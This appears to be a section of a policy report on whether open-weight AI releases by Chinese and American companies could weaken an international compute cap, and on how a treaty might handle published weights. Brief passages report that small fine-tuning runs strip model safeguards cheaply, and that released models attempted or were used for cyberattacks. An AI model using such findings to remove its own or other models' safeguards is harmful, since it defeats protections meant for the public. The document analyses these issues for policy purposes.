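Published models could weaken a compute cap even if no one intended that. Analysts disagree about how much the Chinese state directs Chinese companies' open-weight releases. Those who see the most state direction describe aims such as influence abroad and independence from American technology, and do not claim that the releases target a cap.

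### Two readings of China's open models

Some analysts see the releases as statecraft. Luong, whose paper for the US-China commission describes the two feedback loops, discusses China's policy under the heading "State-Directed Open AI". In her account, Beijing started late and was short of chips. It wanted AI to spread widely without making China dependent on foreign companies, and open models met both goals. She writes that developers innovate "within bounds set by the Party". She warns that China may gain an advantage in industry even if American controls on training compute succeed.

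*Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, a September 2026 article in Homeland Security News Wire, looks at influence abroad. Rakuten AI 3.0, which launched in March as Japan's largest model with some government funding, turned out to be built on DeepSeek-V3. In the article's view, the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July gave Chinese models a political sponsor and an institution to spread them abroad. The article adds that such an institution "can also meter" what it spreads. On this reading, China gains because it can withhold the next model once others depend on the last one. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this with Huawei's telecoms strategy. China gives the weights away, sells the products around them and profits from customers' dependence.

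The same reading fits Washington to some extent. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) point out that both countries' AI plans call for open models and that the rivalry is increasingly about influence over the global AI ecosystem.

Others see the releases as company strategy that the state tolerates but has not made a final decision about. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, rejects the idea that Xi Jinping's July speech committed China to open weights regardless of the risk. Xi set out four views on AI. The first was about openness, but the second was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and "has not yet decided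 precisely how it will strike a balance".

Webster also argues that because Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, officials must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Companies change their release policies for their own reasons. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, probably to bring customers to its cloud business, then returned to publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8 and sought a share of the revenue of other companies that host them.

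The Stanford brief by Meinhardt and colleagues supports this view, concluding that government support contributed substantially to the growth of Chinese open models but was not the only cause, and that it is not guaranteed to continue. Webster co-wrote the brief, so the two works are not independent. Colville, in *AI Under Heaven*, draws a similar conclusion from Xi's wording, arguing that "open source" in the speech is vague enough to let Beijing withhold its most advanced models if it needs to.

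The two readings are close, differing mainly over how much the state plans. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or adapted to a shortage of chips, and the article on statecraft describes Beijing as answering "not with one voice". Neither reading includes weakening a compute cap among the purposes of the releases. The controls Luong discusses are export controls, which one country imposes on another, whereas a cap would bind states that had agreed to it. Webster does not discuss caps, and Kotasthane and colleagues do not include weakening them among their five explanations for China's open releases.

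### Signs that would point to caps

If states were supporting releases to weaken caps, four signs would be likely. Some of these signs would also appear if companies were only looking for customers, so those are weaker evidence.

| Sign | Would ordinary commercial motives produce it too? |
|---|---|
| Official texts link open release to limits on compute | Very unlikely |
| Releases cluster around negotiations | Sometimes, because summits and conferences bring publicity |
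| The state orders companies to publish | Very unlikely |
| Releases continue despite known security costs | Yes, if officials think the benefits are greater |

### Official texts

None of the official texts discussed in earlier sections links publishing weights to a limit on training compute. The Chinese texts are the State Council's 2017 AI plan, its AI Plus policy, Xi's July 2026 speech and the announcement of the draft export catalogue. When reporters asked China's Foreign Ministry in September about calls to slow AI down, its answer did not make this link either, in English or in the Chinese wording that 經濟通 published. The US 2025 AI Action Plan supports open models for reasons of business, research and influence.

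This is weak evidence that the releases aren't aimed at compute caps. These are prominent texts, not the result of a systematic search in Chinese or English, and a search of party journals or military writing might find a link. Officials who planned to undermine an agreement would also have little reason to publish the plan.

Official Chinese statements come closest to addressing compute caps when they argue for fairness. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and its action plan of July 2025 promote open-source AI together with "equal rights to develop and use AI", in implicit contrast with American export controls. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* reports that Xi's July speech warned of "new historical injustices" from unequal access. Some Chinese scholars already suspect American motives. In *US-China AI race must strike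 a balance between security and openness*, Xiao writes that slowing competitors is becoming as important to Washington as staying ahead.

A cap that preserved the American lead would invite the same objection. But Chinese officials could publicly reject an unequal cap on those grounds without releasing any models.

Open weights already help China get around American chip controls. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that once a company publishes a model's weights, Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware and software for it directly. That reduces the advantage of Nvidia's software, although it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. By helping Chinese chips improve, open weights could also weaken a compute cap that relied on a few foreign chip suppliers. Any such effect would occur whatever the publisher intended, and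 Chinese chipmakers would want to tune their products to open models even if nobody had proposed a cap.

### Timing

No governments are known to have negotiated a compute cap, so nobody can test whether releases cluster around such negotiations. The closest available events to test against are the founding of WAICO and the three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

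Kimi K3 is the strongest candidate for a release timed to a political event. Moonshot announced it on 16 July, the day WAICO's founders signed their agreement and the day before Xi's speech. The Straits Times writes that the timing helped maximise the model's impact and that the launch contributed to a sell-off in American and South Korean chip shares. It describes the fit between Chinese openness and Xi's message as "not necessarily by geopolitical design". The signing was unrelated to limiting compute, and Moonshot published the weights only on 27 July, after the conference ended.

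Chinese companies release models so often that some releases will fall close to a summit by chance. Homeland Security News Wire lists five laboratories that each release capable models every few months. If each did so every three months and the releases were evenly spread, one would appear about every 18 days, and every summit would fall within about nine days of a release. Releases would have to fall consistently much closer to summits than that to suggest deliberate timing.

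The most prominent Chinese launch near the Shenzhen meeting was Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, introduced without open weights on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met. Anyone trying to show the Americans that compute caps were pointless would have preferred to release an open model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 15 days before the meeting, but it had set that date when it launched the model in October.

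### Orders to publish

Beijing is not known to have ordered any company to publish weights, but Chinese regulators have many ways to influence companies quietly, so an informal instruction might never become public. Alibaba's behaviour is therefore more informative than the lack of a written order. It withheld weights twice in 2026, although it would be an obvious company to press if the state wanted every strong model published. It is one of China's largest technology companies, depends on official goodwill, and has some of the country's strongest models.

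Officials have put more visible effort into gaining the power to stop releases than into requiring them. By July they were reportedly considering limits on foreign downloads. The export licence proposed in October is milder. It promises automatic approval for open releases, so it would hold back few of them, if any, for now. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that the standards body has begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) concludes that openness has suited both Beijing and the industry so far, but that limits may now be necessary.

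As long as approval is automatic, a licence for an open release would show little about what the government wants, because no official would have weighed the decision. If the ministries replaced automatic approval with a real review, Beijing could approve or block models to suit the negotiations. Approving a model with unusually dangerous capabilities during talks on a cap would then be a deliberate choice, and better evidence of intent than anything available today.

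### Release despite security costs

Only the last of the four signs has clearly appeared. The US and UK governments found in July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and Chinese companies kept publishing strong models. An attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks in the autumn.

Webster explains Beijing's tolerance of open models in several ways unrelated to compute caps. He doubts that Beijing will clamp down for fear of dissidents using the models against the Communist Party, because Chinese platforms verify users' identities and monitor their posts, and the strongest models can require hardware costing millions of dollars. China's networks were already vulnerable to sabotage and espionage by skilled states, so a better hacking model changes an existing threat. A model is dangerous mainly in the hands of someone who also has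 expertise and computing power, and Beijing may not know of any group held back only by the lack of a better open model.

Webster cites a consensus in Silicon Valley that leading open Chinese models are about six months behind the American ones, so American laboratories will probably encounter new dangers first. Chinese officials can also watch what happens there, and may believe that this leaves them time to block a risky release or order changes to it. For biological and chemical weapons, they could ask companies to remove dangerous information from the training data before considering a ban on publication.

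Because these explanations are plausible, continued release is only weak evidence that Beijing is using releases against caps. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that this was true, and that K3's publication was 95% likely if it was and 80% likely if it was not. The release would raise their estimate only to about 12%. These numbers are illustrative, but other probabilities this close together would have a similar effect.

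The autumn releases are slight evidence against the claim that current releases are aimed at compute caps. Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent all reduced the hacking skills of their new models around the time the ministries proposed controls. A state that wanted to make a cap pointless by spreading dangerous capabilities would have had reason to discourage this. It could still want to spread general capability while holding back hacking skills, so this is evidence against only the more hostile version of the claim.

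### What Beijing says about slowing AI

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of more capable models and called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

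China's Foreign Ministry replied two days later. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). In Chinese he spoke of spreading "threat narratives" (威脅敘事), which suggests he was objecting to Amodei's description of China as well as his warnings about AI. The state newspaper Global Times was harsher and called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

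Guo was more conciliatory the next day. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he spoke of the need to "promptly strengthen safeguards" against AI getting out of control, and pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework released that week. He said that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should be the main channel for global governance.

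Guo's two answers reject a slowdown that American companies propose and that comes with restrictions on China, but they take no position on a slowdown in general. Sending the matter to the United Nations could reflect a sincere wish for a broad agreement or be a way to delay one, since a treaty that needs wide consensus would take much longer than one between two governments. In July, Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) had presented China as betting on open-source models "instead" of pacing. That contrast is Euronews' own, and China's support for open source predates the laboratories' calls to slow down by years.

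### What Washington says

President Trump has publicly rejected limits. On 13 September he said the United States was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI, wins", although he allowed that there could be some guardrails. After the Washington summit he told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the Chinese wanted to stop American progress and that America led by a year or more.

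Trump made his clearest statement on 19 November, at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, as quoted in News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his preferred name for AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements that people must manage carefully. A cap on training compute would be the kind of control he opposed.

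Trump's view of sharing is in tension with his administration's support for open models. When asked in September about working with China on AI, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was talking about cooperation between governments, but an American company that published the weights of its best model would give China more access to it than any dialogue could.

### The US-China dialogue and the Shenzhen meeting

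The September summit produced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", with its next session due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments did not fully agree on terminology. The White House said both had accepted "super intelligence", while China's Foreign Ministry, as reported in Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), said that it respected the American choice of term.

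Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of Trump's speech. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Press accounts of the meeting do not make clear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place.

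Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account the following day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement after the talks. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition between the two countries, and that American limits on chips and remote computing were tightening.

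As Bessent described it, the agreement restricts how two armed forces use AI, not how anyone trains it. Releasing a model would not exempt either government, since the rule would apply to any model its commanders used. None of the published accounts of the September or November talks mentions a limit on training compute, cluster size, chip production or the release of weights.

### Refusing a cap and defeating one

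The Trump administration publicly refuses to accept a compute cap, so it has little need to defeat one by releasing models. It can prevent an American commitment by declining to sign, though its support for open models could make a future cap less effective. Releases would be more useful to it for weakening a cap that other countries had agreed to without the United States, but no group of countries was close to such an agreement in late 2026.

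It is less clear whether China's releases are aimed at compute caps. China has praised international governance but has not agreed to limit its own training runs. If a future US government proposed a cap, China could refuse, negotiate, or accept it while letting its companies publish everything the agreement allowed. Only the last would use releases to defeat a cap, and even then other states would find it hard to tell whether China was following a deliberate policy or its companies were simply continuing their current practice.

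Releases can also affect the chances of a cap without anyone planning it. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The Chinese models had therefore given an American official a reason to oppose slowing down. That reason may not have been decisive, because Trump had other grounds for rejecting limits and had been saying for months that the race with China was what mattered. But an American president who wanted a cap would have to answer the same argument, even if the Chinese companies had only been looking for customers.

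## How a compute-cap agreement could handle released weights

Negotiators of a compute cap would have to decide how to treat models that anyone can already download. They could accept those models and limit further training, restrict new releases, change the cap in response to releases, control the chips that run the models, or pay states to hold models back. No treaty has a clause on released weights, so any account of how one would work has to be inferred from draft texts and technical limits.

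Suppose the United States, China and other states have agreed to a cap like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. The day before the cap takes effect, a company in a member state publishes the weights of a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and is about the size of Kimi K3. The model's training compute is 50 times the draft's ceiling for new training runs and two and a half times that of the largest Chinese run known in October 2026.

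### Accepting released models and limiting further training

Scher and colleagues chose this approach. They reason that many older models will already be public, so "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them", but that "it is feasible to prevent large modifications to them". No article of their draft forbids publishing weights. Instead, the lower ceiling for post-training applies to any model that predates the agreement. For the example model, the rules would be:

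| Further training | Share of the original compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Up to 0.02% | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | 0.02 to 0.2% | The developer reports its code, data and expected compute; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve; only listed methods allowed |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | Above 0.2% | Forbidden |

Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting fine-tuning when it reaches 15% of a model's original training compute. For this model, that threshold is 75 times the largest training run the draft permits.

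The draft also limits where people could run the model. Its cluster limit covers memory as well as speed, so even slow chips would have to be in a monitored facility if together they had more memory than 16 H100s. K3 doesn't fit in that much memory, so nobody could lawfully hold a model of its size in the memory of unmonitored chips without compressing it further. At two bits per parameter, it would need about 700 GB and would fit, with some loss of quality.

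Inspectors would also have some control over distillation. Training a student model from scratch on the published model's answers would be a new run, legal up to 10²⁴ FLOP. But runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods that the agreement's technical body has approved, and the draft counts ways of generating training data as methods. The technical body could therefore refuse to approve distillation from strong models, and inspectors would see the training data before the run began.

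None of this stops changes that need little compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. One pass over 50 examples of 1,000 tokens would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on a model like K3, about 1/300,000 of the monitoring threshold.

The draft also leaves unclear whether the compute from successive training runs on one model is added together. If it is not, ten teams could each train the model with 10²² FLOP and pass the improved weights to the next team, without anyone filing a report. Anthony Aguirre's cumulative count would close that gap, because each run's total would include the original 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would also forbid hobbyists from tuning the model, which no inspector could enforce.

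The problem is more serious if the model is dangerous as published. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework focuses on training, and that a system able to cause a catastrophe just by running would require more invasive controls on inference. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously that dangerous. A treaty that automatically accepts every earlier release would also accept models published after that judgement, including ones nobody had tested.

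### Banning publication above a threshold

Under the draft, a company that had kept an old model closed could still publish it after the agreement took effect. Members could prevent this by banning anyone in their jurisdiction from releasing the weights of models above an agreed level. The wording could follow the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear states promise not to transfer weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". Applied to weights, that phrase would cover a private handover to an ally as well as a public download.

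How much a ban on publishing weights adds to an agreement depends on the training cap. If the training cap and the publication limit are both 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban affects only models trained before the cap, because nobody can legally train a new model above the limit. If developers may train with up to 10²⁶ FLOP but publish only models trained with up to 10²⁴, the ban also covers new models between those limits. It would most hurt companies that find customers by publishing weights, while companies that sell access to closed models would face less free competition.

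Members would also have to agree on what to measure. The example model would meet the size threshold in China's draft export catalogue but not the compute threshold. Neither threshold would cover a small model with strong hacking skills, so members would need a common test for dangerous abilities. As one step governments could take now, Scher and colleagues suggest that Washington work with Beijing on standards for open weights and for testing whether models help people make biological and similar weapons.

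In the United States, a ban on publishing model weights might not survive in court. A 1946 law makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for restricting AI research, but note that courts have never settled whether it violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before a final ruling. A publisher of model weights would probably raise the same free-speech objection.

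A ban that began a day after the example release would not cover it. Members could still order websites and cloud companies to stop offering the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility study, lists refusing to deploy unlicensed models among the measures open to cloud providers. Such refusals would cut off most people who rent hardware, but not those with their own chips who had already downloaded the weights. Weights stolen after the ban began would create the same problem. *we need a hardware moratorium now*, a forum post, argues that leaked weights are equivalent to published ones because nobody can recall either.

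### Halting releases from the day of signature

A treaty can take months or years to enter into force after it is signed. States can agree to apply parts of it provisionally in the meantime, so negotiators could have a ban on releases take effect at signature. An explicit clause would be much clearer than the general duty not to defeat a signed treaty's purpose. With such a clause, the company's government in the example would have broken a specific promise if it had signed before the release.

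Other members might still be unable to penalise a violation. Under the draft, the governing council can respond to violations by ordering extra monitoring, requiring a state to give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. But the council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either could block a penalty against itself. As written, the halt would therefore bind smaller members more tightly than these two countries, whose companies publish the strongest models. The council also could not use these powers before the treaty entered into force unless they applied provisionally.

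A halt could also last much longer than intended, since some treaties take decades to enter into force. Negotiators could set the halt to expire after a year unless the signatories renewed it.

An announced signing date would give companies a reason to release weights before it. To reduce that incentive, negotiators could set the cutoff at a date that had already passed, such as the day talks began, and apply stricter rules to models released after it. Cloud companies in member states could not host those models, and any further training of them would need approval. The weights would remain public, but the publisher would lose much of the commercial benefit of rushing the release.

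### Tightening the ceilings when stronger weights appear

Members could respond to a release by changing the limits for everyone. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have relaxed controls on closed models as stronger open ones appeared. A compute cap could instead tighten as stronger open models appear, because the same amount of post-training produces a more capable model when it starts from stronger weights.

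Scher and colleagues propose a procedure for this. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately lower the compute thresholds or the permitted cluster size. The change expires after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. In the example, the head could cut the post-training ceiling from 10²³ to 10²² FLOP on the agreement's first day. If the publisher were American or Chinese, its government could let the cut expire.

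Cutting the ceiling below 10²² FLOP would achieve little by itself, because 16 unmonitored H100s can complete a run of that size in about a week. The technical body would also have to reduce the cluster size allowed without monitoring, and Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible lower limit. Unmonitored runs would then take twice as long, but eight H100s still have just enough memory to hold Kimi K2.6, one of the stronger open models of 2026.

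A lower cap on cluster size is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips fails before controls on known facilities or new chips do. They cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to an owning company, but matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could do better. Even so, at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner.

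If the cap were lowered in response to a release, one company's decision would restrict every laboratory and university in the member states. A state with little interest in training large models might even welcome the lower cap, because it could publish a model it had already finished and thereby constrain its rivals.

### Producing only chips that run approved models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" in a working paper. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal to the science magazine Nautilus. For perhaps ten years, factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. The new chips would specialise in the operations needed for inference and restrict those needed for training. Governments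 would register and control the existing chips until owners replaced them.

Holliday says the new chips could also block any model that had not passed safety standards. In a Mint article, three of the paper's authors describe a stricter version, in which the manufacturer builds an approved model's weights into the chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that the company Taalas already makes chips with a model's weights built in. Each chip runs a single model at about 17,000 tokens per second per user, roughly ten times as fast as a standard AI chip.

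The Mint article does not cover open weights, but a list of approved models would affect them directly. In the example, regulators could leave the published model off the list. People could still run it on older chips, which would become scarcer, or slowly on ordinary computers, so it would become harder to use each year. Neither a publication ban nor a limit on post-training could achieve this. Without a list, an inference-only chip would run whatever weights its owner loaded, though it would still make further training impractical.

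The proposal relies on large violations being hard to hide. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, a scale that is difficult to disguise as other work. Improving a published model can take far less computing power, so members of the agreement would also have to find small groups of old chips.

Replacing old chips with the new ones would also take years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years just to develop secure controls inside chips, although they think existing chips could get some controls sooner. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), a proposal for one such control, cites earlier research that found most enforcement mechanisms were still policy ideas rather than designs engineers could build. The single-model version is further along than the rest, as Taalas's chips show.

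The pause proposal warns that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. Approving some open-weight models would reduce that danger, because several manufacturers could build the same public weights into their chips if the licence allowed it. The plan would also need an exception to Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, which restricts research on more efficient AI chips.

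### Trading restraint for chips or access

States could also offer each other incentives to limit weight releases. Scher and colleagues would reward states for joining with access to chips, with sales between members normally approved and sales to outsiders normally refused. Negotiators could add a condition that a state loses this access if its companies release the weights of models above an agreed level. Alternatively, the country with the strongest closed models could let other members use them through its own servers if they limit their releases.

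The reward would have to be worth more to the state than the release. In the earlier illustration of a state's choice, publishing the first generation of models without a cap brought a net gain of 4, so an offer worth 3 would fail. If Washington offered chips as the reward, it would be supplying a rival whose access to them it had tightened as recently as November 2026.

Timing makes the exchange hard to enforce. A state could accept chips that work for years and then let its companies publish weights, which takes minutes and cannot be reversed. Delivering the chips in yearly batches would limit the loss. As a stronger safeguard against states that leave the agreement, Scher and colleagues suggest new chips that stop working unless several members keep renewing their licences. Once manufacturers can make such locks reliable, members could also refuse renewals after a forbidden release.

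In the example, the state has already benefited from publishing the model and can no longer offer to withhold it. It has also shown that it will let its companies publish, so it could demand more in return for a promise to withhold the next model. If the agreement counted releases from the start of talks, the state would instead lose its first batch of chips.

### What inspectors could verify

Members could see a public release almost immediately, but would find it much harder to establish where the model came from and who was responsible.

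| Question | Best evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Has someone published the weights, and how large is the model? | The download itself | Low |
| How much compute did training take? | Records of a declared run | High if nobody declared the run |
| Did the training happen after the cap began? | Saved copies of known models, chip records | High |
| Did the state approve the release? | Licences, internal messages, witnesses | High unless a licence exists |
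| Did someone steal and leak the weights? | Security records | Very high |
| Did the state privately give the weights to an ally? | Intelligence, witnesses | Very high |

The draft would help inspectors trace where new models came from. Developers must report training runs above 10²² FLOP and hand over copies of the model on request, including the final version. If the weights of a strong model appeared online and matched none of those copies, inspectors would know that someone had either trained a model in secret or published one from before the agreement. Members could distinguish the two by asking developers to deposit digital fingerprints of their older models when the agreement began. A fingerprint identifies an exact copy without revealing the weights, but it would no longer match after a small change to them, so inspectors might also need to compare the models themselves.

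Proving that a government ordered a company to publish a model's weights would usually be difficult, but a treaty can make that proof unnecessary. Scher and colleagues' training rules require each state to prevent prohibited runs by anyone in its jurisdiction. If the same rule applied to releases, China would be responsible for a forbidden release by Moonshot and the United States for one by Meta, whether or not an official had approved it.

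Holding a state responsible for leaked weights would be unfair if a foreign intelligence service had stolen and published them. But a state could also invent such a theft to hide a deliberate release. Members could reduce both problems by requiring developers to meet a common security standard. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* mentions a 2024 list of 167 measures for protecting weights from RAND, an American research organisation. A state could claim a leak with some credibility if its company had followed the agreed measures. If the company had ignored them, the state would be responsible whether the weights were stolen or released deliberately.

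Inspectors inside the companies could look for evidence of whether a release was intentional, such as a plan to publish, a request from a ministry or signs of an intrusion. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors get broad physical access to leading laboratories and can read their internal messages and work logs. But officials could avoid leaving evidence by giving instructions in person, and governments might refuse to let a rival read their companies' messages.

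Whistleblowers could provide evidence that the files lack. Scher and colleagues would protect people who report planned or completed violations, cancel contracts that require them to stay silent, and offer them asylum. They also provide for inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours of a request by the governing council. Since the council decides by consensus, China and the United States could each block inspections of laboratories in their own country, though both could still gather evidence through their own intelligence agencies.

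### Objections to restricting open weights

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions on open weights can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. Countries with little compute would also bear much of the burden. Gomes cites a 2024 count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. The United States and China had 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A country that cannot train a strong model can still download one, adapt it to the local language and keep its data at home. If a treaty banned new releases, that country would lose access to future open models, while the treaty's training limits would only restrict training it could not do anyway.

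If the agreement accepted models that are already public, every country could keep using them, which would answer part of this objection. Access to closed models on foreign servers would be a poor substitute for new releases, since Gomes objects to that kind of dependence. Selling inference-only chips that run approved open models would be better. If sellers kept the chips affordable, a government could run a strong model inside its own borders without gaining much ability to train a more dangerous one.

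Gomes also expects restrictions to push activity out of sight. US authorities broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, enough to do 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in just under four months at full speed. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of 302 organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This evidence concerns chips and workplace rules rather than model releases. If a treaty stopped new releases in both China and the United States, users would have fewer alternatives, but they would still have the models already published.

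Fine-tuning can undermine the safeguards of closed models too, although people often attribute this weakness to open ones. In a 2024 experiment that Gomes describes, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service undermined its safeguards for less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that limiting publication does not fix this weakness. That is true of the safeguards, but the owner of a closed model can refuse fine-tuning requests or withdraw the service.

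Supporters of openness also say that published weights speed up research and keep power from concentrating. Safety researchers outside the companies need weights to study how a model works internally or how further training changes it. Much of this work could continue on models that are already public. Scher and colleagues would also allow approved exceptions for safety evaluations, and the hardwired pause proposal suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. But if companies kept stronger models closed, outside researchers could end up studying systems that no longer resembled the most dangerous ones.

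The danger of concentrated power is harder to answer, because a ban on new releases would protect the owners of the strongest closed models from competition from free models, and the training cap would stop new companies from catching up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse centralised chips and the monitoring of researchers. They reply that a race to superintelligence would be worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has little reason to accept that argument. Their proposed governing council would also let the United States and China amend the treaty without a vote by other members, so Brazil could not block a new restriction on open weights. Members could regulate the prices of closed models, exempt weaker models from the ban, or give countries that depend on open weights a vote on publication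 rules.

Gomes proposes keeping weights public and putting the controls in hardware. Chips would prove what they were running, workloads without such proof would face compute limits, and an institution loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. Gomes concedes that the openness that helps poorer countries also lets people remove safeguards, and that older chips make the transition difficult. In the example, anyone could download and run the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, but the chips would limit large unverified training runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues would lead to a similar outcome for the published model.
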